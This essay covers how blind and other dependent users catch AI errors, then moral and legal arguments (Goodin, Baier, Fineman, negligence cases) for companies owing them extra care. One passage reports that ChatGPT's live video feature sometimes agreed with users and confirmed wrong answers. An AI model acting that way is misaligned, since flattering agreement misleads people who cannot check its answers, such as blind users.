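Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, tested how well 12 blind and low-vision people could spot an app's mistakes. They sent each participant 15 groceries, some of which feel alike, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke or two flavours of LaCroix sparkling water. Participants photographed each item at home, heard the app's label, and said whether they thought it was right and how sure they were. They went through all 15 items twice. When the app's confidence was too low to name an item, it answered "Don't know", and the participant took another photo.

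The app was right 76% of the time. The table gives the average number of attempts per participant, out of about 30.

| | Participant accepted the label | Participant rejected the label |
|---|---|---|
| App was right | 21.8 | 0.8 |
| App was wrong | 3.7 | 3.2 |

On average, participants caught 49% of the errors, though this varied a lot between people. They did no better the second time (46%, against 51% the first time), and they decided faster. Eight of the 12 didn't think spotting errors was difficult.

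Participants rejected fewer than 4% of the correct labels (top right of the table), and when they called a label wrong, they were right about four times out of five. People who were guessing, or who distrusted the app in general, would have rejected many more correct labels. Participants seem to have had good evidence about some items and hardly any about others.

Hong and Kacorri think participants missed so many errors partly because items of the same type can have a similar shape, texture and weight. One participant said it was easy to tell that the app had confused diced tomatoes with chicken broth, because broth is more liquid. Another didn't notice that the app had misnamed a can of LaCroix until it called the second can apricot too.

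The participants' confidence is harder to excuse, because someone who knows they can't check an answer should say they are unsure. Participants were certain or very certain in 84% of the cases where they accepted a wrong label, compared with 90% where they accepted a right one. About 86% of the labels they accepted were right, so feeling sure of nearly nine in ten was not far off on average, but they were hardly more doubtful about the wrong labels than the right ones.

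The 49% figure for 15 groceries doesn't carry over directly to daily life. Participants knew which items were in the set, and the researchers had told them to look for errors, which probably made them more alert than people normally are. But they had little reason to try hard with a can of fizzy water, and would presumably be more careful with a medicine. The app was also an older kind of image recogniser that gave a short label. Hong and Kacorri expect errors to be harder to find in the long descriptions that apps like Be My AI produce.

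The experiment had no sighted group, and sighted people would have looked at the cans. Speech recognition allows a fairer comparison because sighted people can also be tested without visual cues. Hong and Kacorri cite an earlier study with blind and sighted participants, in which people missed more than half of the errors without such cues.

There is also evidence that users can be too trusting. Hong and Kacorri cite another study in which blind people tended to trust automatic captions on social media even when the captions made no sense. They also interviewed their own participants about the apps they used. In nine of the 20 pairings of a person and an app, the person never checked the app's answers. One of these participants said of Seeing AI, "If it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it."

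In six of the 20 combinations, the person said they had never come across an error. Some of them had probably missed errors. Another participant said, "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know." This is a basic problem with asking people how well they spot mistakes, because they can only describe the ones they caught.

### How practised users check

Rahaf Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people for *Misfitting With AI*, and many had become skilled at catching errors. One shakes cans to tell beans from corn. Another recognised a lavender shirt by its fabric, although the app described it as light blue. A school employee used Be My AI to read the extension number on an office phone, then rang the number to check it and reached the school counsellor.

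Several participants had learned how the software tends to fail. Text recognition often reads "m" as "rn", so one participant automatically corrects "dot corn" to "dot com" in web addresses. Another, whose app read the name on a packet as "Heetos", had never heard of that brand and concluded that the packet said "Cheetos". Participants advised beginners to play with the apps and learn their weaknesses, but only on tasks where a wrong answer couldn't hurt them.

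These skills may be less useful with newer tools, because a language model's mistakes usually come in fluent, sensible prose. All 26 participants used Seeing AI, but only seven used Be My AI at the time of the interviews in autumn 2023. But even Seeing AI could make a plausible mistake, such as reading "10/01" on some paperwork as a deadline of October 1st when the date was January 10th.

Scepticism can also lead users to doubt correct descriptions, and checking doesn't always resolve the doubt. One participant doubted Be My AI when it described a vending machine in the staff room, because the other schools they had worked in didn't have one there. A colleague confirmed that the machine was real. Another participant tried two apps on the same room, but one described a clock and the other a hat, so the comparison didn't help them.

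Interviews suggest that people save their checking for when an error would matter, as the cost account predicts. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, spoke to six people who use AI tools. One doesn't care whether a can is Coke or Pepsi but double-checks anything to do with medicine. Another calls a volunteer if the AI acts strangely when reading a document or identifying money. Paasch (2025), in *Når generativ AI fejler*, a Danish master's thesis, likewise found that the trust of six blind users of Be My AI varied with the function, the context and the consequences.

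Users' checks vary in reliability. One participant in Sakib and colleagues' interviews scans a can's barcode and checks whether the AI's description matches. This is a strong check because the barcode identifies the product without the AI interpreting a picture. Another takes three or four photos from different angles and trusts an answer that keeps coming up. This helps if a new angle shows more of the label. If every photo misses the same small print, though, the model may make the same guess each time, so matching answers add little evidence that the guess is right.

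The easiest check is to ask the AI whether it is sure. One participant described asking this about a red shirt, after which the AI apologised and said the shirt was maroon. It may have re-examined the image, or it may just have agreed with the user's doubt. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, watched eight blind and visually impaired people use ChatGPT's live video feature and found that its tendency to agree sometimes led it to confirm things that were wrong. It also sometimes asked them to check something by looking. A model may also keep its original answer when questioned. When one of Alharbi's participants asked whether the "hiking pole" in a photo was really a white cane, Be My AI still called it a hiking pole.

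Follow-up questions take time as well. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 418 interactions between 11 blind people and Be My AI. Participants averaged three turns per conversation, and one conversation had 21. The app's replies were typically about ten times as long as what the person typed or said, so each extra question meant listening to another long answer. Participants still wanted better ways to verify answers when the stakes were high.

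If people miss errors largely because they have no practical way to check, they should check more once they have one. Liu, Dua and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can*. They built a map that blind people explore with a finger on a laptop's trackpad while an AI system answers questions about the places they touch. Some of the 14 participants used the map to check by hand what the AI had said about where things were. The study had no comparison version without the touchable map, and because the AI's answers drew on the same map data, checking by hand couldn't reveal mistakes in that data.

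Some users are clearly skilled at doubting AI outputs, but we can't tell from the interviews how common this is, and they could be a minority. The teams of Alharbi, Sakib and Dey all recruited participants through the National Federation of the Blind, an American membership organisation, and looked for people who already used AI tools. Someone who tried an app once and gave up wouldn't qualify, and someone who trusts every answer may be less likely to volunteer for an hour's interview about it. Sakib and Dey also belong to the same research group, so their interviews aren't fully independent.

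Even skilled sceptics may struggle to catch errors made by AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on a user's behalf. Sakib and colleagues point out that a person can't check an agent's scheduling decision by taking three photos of it. If the agent makes a mistake at the second of ten steps, it may have sent the message or paid the bill before a blind user hears that anything is wrong, and by then it is too late to call a volunteer.

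### Blaming the photo

People who notice an error also have to work out what caused it. Sakib and colleagues found that participants often blamed low-stakes errors on their own camera work. "It's garbage in, garbage out," said one, who explained that the AI can't identify an object if the lighting or distance is wrong. One of Alharbi's participants wondered whether some inaccuracies were due to "my picture taking skills".

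Users who blame their photos for a model's errors are often partly right. Garg and colleagues' tests showed that models make more mistakes on flawed photos. But when Gemini identified a blurred can of kidney beans as sliced strawberries, the photo was only part of the problem, because the model could have asked for another one.

Someone who blames errors on their own bad photos will try to take better ones, and may then trust the answer too much when a photo seems good. They also have less reason to complain, so the deployer may never hear about the error. Sakib and colleagues argue that this self-blame protects the model from scrutiny. Their evidence is six interviews, and the "garbage in" comment was about an AI failing to identify something, which is easier to notice than a wrong identification.

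### Older adults

The experiments give only mixed support to the idea that older people are more likely to believe a faulty machine. The idea is plausible because older people may know less about computers and how they fail, and some may have lost confidence in their own judgement and assume that the machine knows better.

In 2003, *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability* reported on 45 young and 45 elderly adults who searched X-ray images of luggage. Some had an automated aid that caught 90% of the targets but raised a false alarm on 25% of the bags without a target. The aid made the young adults better at telling bags with targets from bags without them. It did not help the elderly adults do this, which suggests that they made too little use of its advice. The two groups thought the aid was about equally reliable, so a lower opinion of it doesn't seem to explain why the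 elderly adults used it too little.

Older people also seem to weigh the consequences of errors against the burden of checking. In a counting task with an imperfect aid, 16 people aged 65 to 74 and 16 people aged 18 to 28 relied on the aid less as the penalty for its errors rose, and more as the penalty for checking rose. These results match what this explanation predicts, although the penalties were part of a laboratory task and the groups were small.

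Unlike these aids, chatbots talk like people, which may matter. *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance* (Pak et al., 2012) compared younger and older adults' use of a decision aid with a few human-like features. The features mainly affected the younger adults' trust, but they influenced how much both groups depended on the aid. So people's reliance on a human-like system can change without much change in the trust they report. A blind participant in Alharbi's interviews had a similar worry about Be My AI, asking whether people would take its answers more seriously because it sounds human.

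The widower who asks a chatbot about his new pills at three in the morning is in a different situation. People in the luggage experiment could look at the X-ray and judge for themselves, but he can't examine how two drugs interact. Today's 70-year-olds have also used computers for much longer than the elderly people of 2003 had. If he accepts a wrong answer, it may be more because it's late and he's alone than because of his age. A 30-year-old with the same pills and nobody to ask would have the same trouble.

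Age is also a poor guide to how careful people are. Dey and colleagues interviewed a woman who thought her mother's generation lacked digital literacy, and who said much the same about Gen Z coworkers who had grown up with the technology. She was talking about what people disclose to AI tools, but carelessness about errors could be spread just as evenly across age groups.

### People who read poorly

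People who can see but can't read have different ways of checking an AI's answer than blind people do. A farmer who asks a voice assistant about pesticide can see that the drum is the right colour and the liquid looks normal, but he can't compare the assistant's figure with the one on the label. Many blind people could have a phone read the label aloud and look up the product online with a screen reader, which he may never have learned to use.

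The sources that made people warier of wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' research would help him less. He could ask the assistant to read a linked safety leaflet to him, but he would then be checking the figure with the same assistant that may have invented it.

He can still test the assistant on things he knows. If he asks when to plant a crop he has grown for 30 years and gets a silly answer, he learns that the assistant can be wrong. Alharbi's participants recommend the same strategy to beginners, and it doesn't require reading. But an assistant that gets planting dates right may still get a pesticide dose wrong, especially if it misheard the product's name.

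His only remaining way to check the answer is to visit the neighbour who can read, who lives an hour away. If checking is worthwhile only when the stakes justify the effort, a two-hour round trip is too long for a question about the weather but well worth making to avoid ruining a crop. If he stays at home and gets the dose wrong, he may have trusted the assistant too much, or he may have had nobody to watch the animals. An interviewer who asked only whether he trusts AI couldn't tell which was the reason.

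An experiment could test whether people with limited literacy miss errors in AI answers because they have no easy way to check them or because they trust them too much. Researchers could give participants a mixture of right and wrong spoken answers, and offer half of them a quick and free way to check, such as a person on the phone who reads the label back. If that half caught most of the errors, the missing check was the problem. If they rarely called, or called no more often about pesticide than about soup, the worry about misplaced trust would be much better founded.

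## Why dependence can create a duty

People who can't check an AI system's answers are more likely to be harmed by its mistakes. That alone doesn't mean anyone owes them extra care, since people run many risks that are nobody else's responsibility. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin makes an influential argument that dependence does create a duty. The book deals with families, professionals and the welfare state, but its reasoning applies to software companies too.

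### Goodin's argument

Most people accept that a mother owes more to her own child than to a stranger's, and that a doctor owes more to her patients than to people she has never met. Philosophers call these special obligations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Special Obligations*, distinguishes from the natural duties we owe to everybody. Goodin asks where special obligations come from, and his argument goes roughly like this:

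1. We have special responsibilities to our families, friends, clients and patients.
2. Agreements can't explain all of these responsibilities, because we never agreed to some of them.
3. In each case, one person's interests are especially vulnerable to what the other does, and this explains the responsibility better. The greater the vulnerability, the greater the responsibility.
4. People outside these relationships can be just as vulnerable to our choices, so we have similar responsibilities to them.

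So whoever can most affect a dependent person's interests owes that person the most, even if the two have never met.

Families provide the easiest support for the second premise. As *Parental Responsibility*, a commentary on the book, points out, people don't generally choose their children the way they choose business associates. Doctors and lawyers do make agreements with the people they serve, but *Professional Responsibilities*, from the same series, explains that Goodin thinks their duties arise from the client's vulnerability rather than the contract. A surgeon can't escape the duty to operate carefully by getting the patient to sign a form. According to *Promises and Contracts*, Goodin even thinks that promises bind us mainly because other people plan around them.

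Goodin treats vulnerability as a relation between people. *The Vulnerability Principle* quotes his remark that one is always vulnerable "to particular agents with respect to particular sorts of threats". An airline passenger who stops breathing is vulnerable in this sense to the nurse a few rows back, who could resuscitate him, but not to the philosopher in the next seat, who doesn't know how. The example also shows that a person can be vulnerable to what someone fails to do.

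The third premise is the most doubtful. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* accepts that some special duties arise without consent, but argues that others may still require it, so a mixed account could be right. Vulnerability may explain why sick people have a claim to a doctor's help without explaining why one particular doctor must help rather than another. Promises are also a problem for Goodin. If a man promises a dying friend to scatter her ashes at sea, he seems bound to do it, even though she will be dead and have no plans that depend on it. In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), Goodin suggests that when critics bring contrived cases like this against utilitarianism, we might revise our intuitions instead of the theory. That is less convincing here, because people often make promises like this one.

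The duty also doesn't seem to grow steadily with the power to help. Suppose a man will die without a new kidney, and only one person in his town is a match. She has more power to help him than almost anyone, but most people think she may refuse. How much she must do for him depends partly on how much she would have to give up. A company that could remove a serious risk by adding a button to its app can't claim that this would require too great a sacrifice.

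### Users whom nobody invited

Goodin's main opponents are voluntarists, who believe that special responsibilities bind people because they chose to take them on. Their view protects people from having large duties imposed on them. If I start relying on a neighbour's porch light to find my keys, my reliance doesn't oblige him to keep it on.

Suppose a company releases a vision-language model for processing invoices. Blind people discover that it reads labels well and tell one another, and within a year thousands of them use it to read their post and medicine labels. The company never advertised to them or tested the model with them.

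On a voluntarist view, the company owes these users what it has promised in its terms and advertising, plus the ordinary duty not to harm people carelessly. If the terms exclude medical use, it has declined any special responsibility for the medicines. On Goodin's view, the company acquired a responsibility as the users' interests came to depend on its choices. An update that made the model guess more often at blurred print could now hurt people, whether or not anyone at the company had decided to serve them. The company can't act on what it has no way of knowing, but it can no longer claim ignorance once blind users begin writing in for help.

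A voluntarist could reply that the company chose to offer the model to the public, and so accepted responsibility for anyone who might foreseeably use it. This is reasonable, but it brings the two views close together. The company agreed to release a product, not to look after blind people, so the argument now depends mainly on the users' foreseeable exposure to harm.

Voluntarism has a further problem when the parties are very unequal. The philosopher Annette Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that contracts suit adults who aren't intimate and have roughly equal power to enforce the rules, and that slaves, young children and ill people have never fully had the standing to make them. The farmer who can't read may have tapped "accept" on the voice assistant's terms, but he didn't know what they said and couldn't bargain over them. If agreement settles what the company owes, the people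 least able to negotiate will probably get the least care.

The two views agree about some products. Be My Eyes built an app for blind people, and OpenAI quoted one of the app's testers in its system card, so both companies knew who would use the model and chose to go ahead.

### The widower's pills

Later writers have described vulnerability in ways that point to different remedies. A single case makes their differences easier to see. Suppose a widower who lives alone feels dizzy at three in the morning and asks a chatbot whether his new pills could be the cause, and it wrongly tells him they couldn't.

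Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, distinguish three overlapping kinds of vulnerability. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body and needing other people, and it varies with factors such as age and health. Situational vulnerability comes from a person's circumstances and may be brief or lasting. In Edinburgh Law School's *Vulnerability Part 1 with Wendy Rogers* (2021), Rogers explains that everybody bleeds, but some people are much more likely to get cut. Pathogenic vulnerability arises from abusive relationships, injustice, or attempts to help that make things worse. Mackenzie (2020), in *Vulnerability, Insecurity and the Pathologies of Trust and Distrust*, gives the example of a homeless teenager who flees abuse at home and is abused again in the shelter that takes her in.

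The widower is inherently vulnerable because drugs can harm his ageing body. His situation makes him more vulnerable, because he lives alone and his doctor's surgery is shut. If the local health service had closed its night phone line on the grounds that people could ask a chatbot instead, his vulnerability would be partly pathogenic. Even if the managers meant well, he would have lost the person who used to ask what other tablets he was taking.

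Rogers and colleagues also distinguish dispositional (potential) vulnerabilities from occurrent (present) ones. Anyone who takes pills could have a bad reaction, but the widower may be having one now. The distinction helps to set priorities, since a company can't treat every user as an emergency. The taxonomy doesn't determine who is responsible. In *Vulnerability*, Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2013) list who bears primary responsibility as a separate question that any ethics of vulnerability has to answer.

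The bioethicist Florencia Luna describes vulnerability as layers. As *A queer feminist posthuman framework for bioethics* explains, she objects to calling a whole group vulnerable because the label suggests that its members are inherently so, when particular conditions have made them vulnerable. According to *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, a person can acquire or lose these layers one at a time. A layer may lie dormant until an event triggers it, and some layers cascade, making others worse, according to *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare*.

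For the widower, the dizzy spell is the trigger. His age, the new prescription and the hour are separate layers. His isolation is probably the cascading one, because nobody is there to doubt the chatbot's answer, notice if he gets confused or drive him to hospital. Luna thinks the most serious layers, including cascading ones, deserve attention first, though *Layered vulnerability and researchers' responsibilities* adds that these can be the hardest to deal with. A chatbot company can't cure his isolation, but it could remove one of the other layers by putting him through to a night pharmacist.

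The legal theorist Martha Fineman would object to singling out the widower. In *Universality, Vulnerability, and Collective Responsibility* (2021), she argues that vulnerability is universal and constant, and the law should stop sorting people into "vulnerable populations". Resilience, her term for the ability to cope with vulnerability, comes from resources that families, workplaces, health systems and other institutions provide. On this view, the widower's body is fragile in the way everybody's is, and the question is why nobody qualified answers the phone at night.

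Fineman thinks that some relationships, such as those between doctor and patient or parent and child, are unavoidably unequal. In *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality* (2017), she argues that treating the two sides as equals can be unjust, and that the law should instead set out the stronger side's responsibilities. The relationship between a chatbot company and a man using its chatbot alone at night seems unequal in the same way, though it isn't one of her examples.

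Mackenzie reports that some critics consider it trivially true that everyone is vulnerable. The claim also doesn't help a company decide whose questions need the most care. But Fineman's approach includes institutions that we would overlook if we examined only the widower's own weaknesses.

Baier defines trust, as a first approximation, as a kind of "accepted vulnerability". Someone who trusts another person is exposed to that person's malice or indifference but doesn't expect either. This differs from mere reliance. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time, and they might have been disappointed if he had slept in, but he wouldn't have let them down. By this standard, the widower relies on the chatbot and, if he trusts anyone, trusts the people who run it. He needn't have decided to trust them. In her *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997), Baier says she never meant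 that trust has to begin with a voluntary act of acceptance.

People can also rely on someone they no longer trust, like shoppers who keep buying food from the only local shop after a poisoning. Many disabled people seem to rely on AI tools without trusting them. They would have less reason to feel betrayed by a wrong answer, but it could hurt them just as badly, so a duty that protected only trusting users would leave out some of the most dependent ones.

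Baier suggests that for trust to be proper, the trusted party should have had some opportunity to refuse it or to warn the other person. Be My Eyes gives such a warning when it tells users not to scan medicines, though many of the people in Garg and colleagues' survey would still rely on AI alone for a medicine label. On Baier's account, the warning seems to weaken a user's complaint that the company betrayed them. Goodin's account counts the warning only to the extent that it makes people safer, and a warning that offers no alternative may not make them much safer.

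Under Baier's moral test, a trust relationship is bad to the extent that one side relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew of that reliance. If the company keeps the widower as a customer only because he doesn't know how often its AI gets drug questions wrong, the relationship fails. If he knows the error rate and stays because the answers are still useful to him, it may pass. The test works less well for loneliness, because learning that a company profits from his loneliness doesn't make a man less lonely. Baier admits that her test looks at only two parties at a time and ignores the wider network of trust. That limitation matters in the widower's case, where a developer, a deployer and a health service all had a part in his bad night.

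### How far the duty goes, and whose it is

If everyone is vulnerable to everyone else in some way, Goodin's principle could demand almost anything. He replies that it is "first and foremost an argument for aiding those in dire need". Rogers and colleagues also give priority to vital needs, meaning needs that a person can't escape and that cause serious harm if unmet. They add that what counts as vital depends partly on the person's situation. Advice about a possible drug reaction is clearly a vital need. Knowing the colour of a shirt usually isn't, though it might be for a blind man dressing for a funeral.

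Another objection is that the duty falls on whoever happens to be nearby. Goodin largely accepts this. He writes that duties are often "things that just happen to you", and he treats the history of a relationship as irrelevant to the responsibilities in it. Rogers and colleagues side with the philosopher Eva Kittay, who argues that history does matter. If a man's relatives abandon him, it seems unfair that the neighbour who once brought him soup should have to care for him permanently.

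Kittay is probably right about the neighbour, but her point helps AI companies less than it might seem to. They built the product and put it in front of people, usually for money, so they aren't bystanders. Still, the company created the widower's exposure to wrong answers but had nothing to do with his wife's death or the closed surgery. That history suggests he has a stronger claim on it for better answers than for companionship in the evenings.

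If the duty belongs to whoever is best placed to help, a government that has cut its night services could argue that the widower is now the chatbot company's responsibility. Goodin didn't intend this, since he uses the same principle to defend public welfare. In *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?* (1988), he treats special responsibilities as a way of assigning to particular agents the duties that everyone has. When someone has no protector, as with refugees, the general duty remains. Fineman places the responsibility first with the state, because it creates and regulates the institutions that people depend on. In *Understanding the Duty to Care* (2024), she prefers to describe care as a responsibility of the state rather than as an individual's right.

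Goodin's idea that people are vulnerable to particular agents for particular things offers a reasonable way to divide responsibility. The developer controls how readily the model answers a drug question without knowing what else the person takes. The deployer decides whether to market the chatbot for health advice, what to tell users about errors, and whether a worried person can reach a human. The state can pay for a pharmacist to answer at night and can require companies to report serious mistakes.

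These shares of responsibility overlap, and each party will be tempted to wait for the others. If one party fails, the others still have duties, though what they should do may change. For example, if no pharmacist is available at night, the company doesn't have to set up a health service, but it does have to stop telling people to "ask your pharmacist" at that hour.

There is also a duty to make people less dependent. Goodin says we ought to eliminate "morally unacceptable vulnerabilities and dependencies", and he warns that people who control something others need and can't get elsewhere have an opportunity to exploit them. Moellendorf (2020) describes two ways to reduce vulnerability: weaken whatever threatens the person, or make the person better able to resist it. Making a model more accurate weakens the threat, while giving users an easy way to check its answers helps them resist it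 and would still help when the model was wrong. Companies may be slow to provide such a check, since a user who can easily check an answer elsewhere can also easily leave.

### The harm in the label

Calling people vulnerable can hurt them even when the aim is to protect them. In 1996, disabled people in Britain won the right to direct payments, which let them buy the help they wanted. *Re-moralising 'Vulnerability'* (2012) discusses the New Labour government's later change to the plans for the scheme, alongside other measures that addressed disabled people's presumed vulnerabilities. If officials presume that someone is too vulnerable to manage the payments, that person loses the choice the scheme was meant to give.

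Rogers and colleagues trace much of the labelling of people as "vulnerable" in medical research to the Belmont Report, a 1979 American document that singled out groups such as racial minorities, poor people and the very sick for special protection. Protection often meant keeping people out of studies, so doctors knew less about which treatments worked for them. *Shared decision making in mental health* likewise argues that the label ends up leaving people with mental illness unprotected. An AI company could easily repeat the mistake by barring "vulnerable" people from testing its chatbot, because it would then learn nothing about the errors that affect them most.

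Luna's layers partly answer this, because they tie vulnerability to a person's situation rather than to a kind of person. The frail man of 85 who reads his own leaflets and rings his own pharmacist has fewer layers than the widower, though both would count as "elderly". Fineman drops the category of especially vulnerable people. Rogers and colleagues keep it, but want any help to support people's ability to run their own lives. They compare an emergency intervention in Aboriginal communities in Australia's Northern Territory, which they think created new vulnerabilities, with a proposal for disability insurance that would cover everyone.

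A company that wants to help the widower still has the practical difficulty of recognising his situation, and a guess that he is old and alone could offend him even if it was right. It would be less insulting to offer the night pharmacist to anyone who asks about a drug reaction, including people who already have a doctor to ask.

### More care, but not necessarily a later release

Goodin's argument shows that a company owes the widower more care than it owes someone who can easily check the same answer. It depends only on the claim that when a company knows its choices can seriously hurt people who can't protect themselves, and can reduce the danger without an unreasonable burden, it has a reason to do so. Vulnerability doesn't have to explain every special duty. A voluntarist who thinks the company accepted responsibility for its foreseeable users could agree.

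More care could mean testing the chatbot on questions like the widower's, telling him how often it is wrong, or giving him someone to call. It could also mean setting a higher standard for release, but that needs further argument, because withholding the chatbot can harm him too. Waiting until it improves might protect him if he would call his daughter instead. But if he would otherwise stop taking all his pills, the delay could do him more harm than the chatbot's mistakes. Whether a flawed product can wrong someone it leaves better off, and how much say he should have in the matter, are separate questions.

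## Negligence law and product-safety rules

Courts and regulators already require more care for people who are easily hurt. In 1950, British judges ruled that a council should have given goggles to a one-eyed mechanic, even if it didn't have to give them to his colleagues. American companies have to test medicine caps on people aged 50 to 70. A rule that AI companies must take more care over blind users would therefore not be new. The harder questions are how much extra care to require and whether a chatbot's advice counts as a product.

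Negligence law makes people pay for harm that they carelessly cause. The injured person has to show that the other side owed a duty of care, took less care than the duty demanded, and so caused the injury. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for how much care is enough. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident without it, and *L* is the size of the loss, then leaving the precaution out is careless when

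*B* < *P* × *L*

Dependence can raise either *P* or *L*. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided a case about each.

### A mechanic with one good eye

*Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950) is the House of Lords case about the size of the loss. Edward Paris worked in a council garage and was practically blind in his left eye from a wartime injury, which his employers had known about since a medical examination in 1946. The council had not given him goggles. In May 1947, he hit a bolt with a steel hammer while taking a vehicle apart, and a chip of metal flew into his right eye, leaving him completely blind.

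The trial judge awarded Paris £5,250. The Court of Appeal overturned this, holding that an employer must consider whether a worker is more likely to be hurt, but not whether the same accident would hurt him more. Paris's blind eye didn't make metal more likely to hit his good one, so in the court's view it didn't change what the council owed him. The Lords restored the finding of negligence by three to two and sent the amount of the award back to the Court of Appeal.

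Lord Simonds dissented, although he agreed that an employer owes a duty to each worker individually and saw no reason to ignore how badly an accident would hurt that worker. He thought the trial judge had ignored how serious the risk was in the first place. A council officer had testified that in 37 years he had never seen a mechanic wear goggles for such repairs. Another witness hadn't worn them even when he ran his own business. Simonds concluded that an employer was not negligent in failing to provide goggles for this work in general, and he could not uphold the ruling in Paris's favour either.

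The majority's argument seems stronger. Goggles are cheap, so a small chance of total blindness can justify them even if the same chance of losing one of two eyes does not. The custom Simonds relied on also presumably developed among mechanics with two good eyes. An AI company would have a similar problem if it defended itself by saying that nobody in the industry tests on blind people's photos. Still, Simonds was right to ask for evidence about the risk, since a terrible outcome doesn't show that anyone should have expected it.

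Suppose a man tells a chatbot in March that he takes a blood thinner, and in June he asks it which painkiller is best for a sore knee. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, the company is in much the same position as Stepney council, because it has information showing that he is at greater risk. A careless answer that would give most people an upset stomach could give him a serious bleed.

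### A tool handle across the pavement

Haley was blind and walked alone every morning from his home in a London suburb to catch a bus to work. One morning, electricity board workers had dug a trench in the pavement. According to Casemine's case summary, *Haley v. London Electricity Board*, they laid a punner (a heavy, long-handled tool) across the path instead of a fence. Its handle sloped from a few inches above the ground at the kerb to about two feet at the railings. Quimbee's *Haley v. London Electricity Board* gives the obstacle's height as eight or nine inches. Haley's white stick missed it, and he tripped, fell, hit his head and went deaf.

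Two courts rejected Haley's claim because the handle and the warning signs were good enough for people who could see. The House of Lords unanimously reversed them in July 1964 (the case is usually dated 1965, after the volume of law reports it appears in). The Lords held that the board had to take reasonable care for blind pedestrians too, and that a light fence about two feet high, of the kind the Post Office already used, would have been enough.

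The board argued that it owed no special duty to people it had no notice of. The Lords replied, in effect, that everyone has notice of blind people. *The Right to Live in the World* (tenBroek, 1966) recounts the figures they relied on: 7,321 registered blind people in the London area and about 107,000 in Great Britain, or roughly one person in 500. Jacobus tenBroek, a blind legal scholar who founded the National Federation of the Blind, thought the Lords had merely caught up with what blind people were already doing.

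Paris had only one good eye, so the same accident harmed him more than it would have harmed a fully sighted worker. Haley was blind and couldn't notice the danger in time, which made an accident more likely. Dependence on an AI can likewise make a wrong answer more likely to hurt the user or make the harm more severe, and Hand's formula accounts for both likelihood and severity.

Suppose an app misreads 2% of medicine labels, and acting on a wrong reading costs the user £200 on average in illness and lost time. These numbers are invented. If sighted users miss one error in 20, their expected loss is 0.02 × 0.05 × £200, or 20p per label. If blind users miss half the errors, as Hong and Kacorri's participants did with groceries, their expected loss is £2 per label. A human check that costs £1 per label and catches every error is worth providing for the blind users but not for the sighted ones.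 But it is also worth providing for a sighted user who takes a drug that makes a mix-up ten times as harmful, because his expected loss is also £2.

Judges seldom make calculations like these, and tenBroek observed that textbook writers discussed balancing risk against cost more than the courts did. But comparing risk with cost explains why the same precaution can be optional for most people and required for a few.

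### What counts as a reasonable precaution

In Haley's case, the Lords required only a fence that a blind person's stick would touch. It didn't have to be strong enough to stop a man from falling into the trench, and the board could assume that a blind person walking alone had learned to use a stick. Lord Denning had warned in the Court of Appeal that barricades would be "too great a tax on the ordinary businesses of life", and the Lords avoided this problem by choosing a precaution that cost almost nothing. They drew on a 1920 Scottish case in which the judges thought it would be too much to make a city pad its lampposts.

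tenBroek thought the standard was still too low. Only a small share of blind people used canes at the time, and fewer had trained with one, so the towel-rail fence protected the most skilled walkers and left out the rest. An AI company could make a similar assumption about its users. A safeguard that works for someone who knows to take three photos from different angles may do nothing for someone who lost their sight last year.

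Users may also need to take care themselves, because courts can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was careless too (contributory negligence). tenBroek describes a Pennsylvania ruling that a blind salesman was automatically at fault for walking without a cane, a guide dog or a companion. He had stepped on a pile of dirt beside an unguarded trench, and the dirt gave way. tenBroek doubted that a cane would have saved him, since several other people had fallen into holes while using their canes carefully. The state legislature later reversed the rule.

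A company might likewise argue that a user who took the wrong tablet should have called a volunteer, and sometimes that would be fair. But Dorfman (2017), in *Negligence and Accommodation*, argues that courts in practice hold defendants to a fixed standard of care and judge injured people more by their own capacities. If so, a company can't excuse itself by saying that it did its best with a small team. A court would also ask what this particular user could have done, which might be very little at three in the morning with a pill due and no volunteer available.

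### Users a company knows about and users it should expect

Stepney council knew about Paris's eye, while the electricity board had never heard of Haley but should have expected blind pedestrians. A company that deploys an app for blind people is in a position closer to the council's, since it knows that nearly every user is unable to check a photo by looking. A company that runs a general chatbot is closer to the board's position. If one in 500 of its 100 million users is blind, it has 200,000 blind users, and many more who read poorly or live alone, so it can hardly say that it didn't expect them. It has a better excuse for not anticipating a rare allergy that nobody mentioned, because the Lords distinguished blindness from unusual conditions that nobody could foresee.

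The burden of a precaution also differs between the two products. Suppose an extra confirmation step takes five seconds. In an app that only blind people use, that is five seconds for each blind person protected. In the general chatbot, 500 people go through the step for every blind user, which adds up to about 42 minutes. The same step could therefore be reasonable in the app and excessive in the chatbot. The two-foot fence hardly slowed sighted walkers, and a chatbot company can reduce the burden on its other users by showing the step only when someone photographs a medicine.

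The company could also try to find out who needs help. American courts expected roughly this of railways, whose staff could see their passengers. In the cases that tenBroek collected, staff had to give reasonable help once they knew about a passenger's disability or, in some courts, should have noticed it. The courts didn't expect them to notice much. "Sleepiness and blindness look the same," tenBroek remarked about one case, in which a blind man slept past his stop and the crew let him off in a railway yard in the middle of the night. He looked for the station for over an hour before an engine hit him. The court decided that the company wasn't negligent in failing to help him to the station.

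Users may also give a chatbot signs that they depend on it, such as mentioning that they are blind or asking ten times a day what is in front of the camera. A company that remembers such details to make its product more appealing will find it hard to justify ignoring them when considering safety. But a strict duty to notice these signs would give companies a reason to record who is disabled, which many users would dislike.

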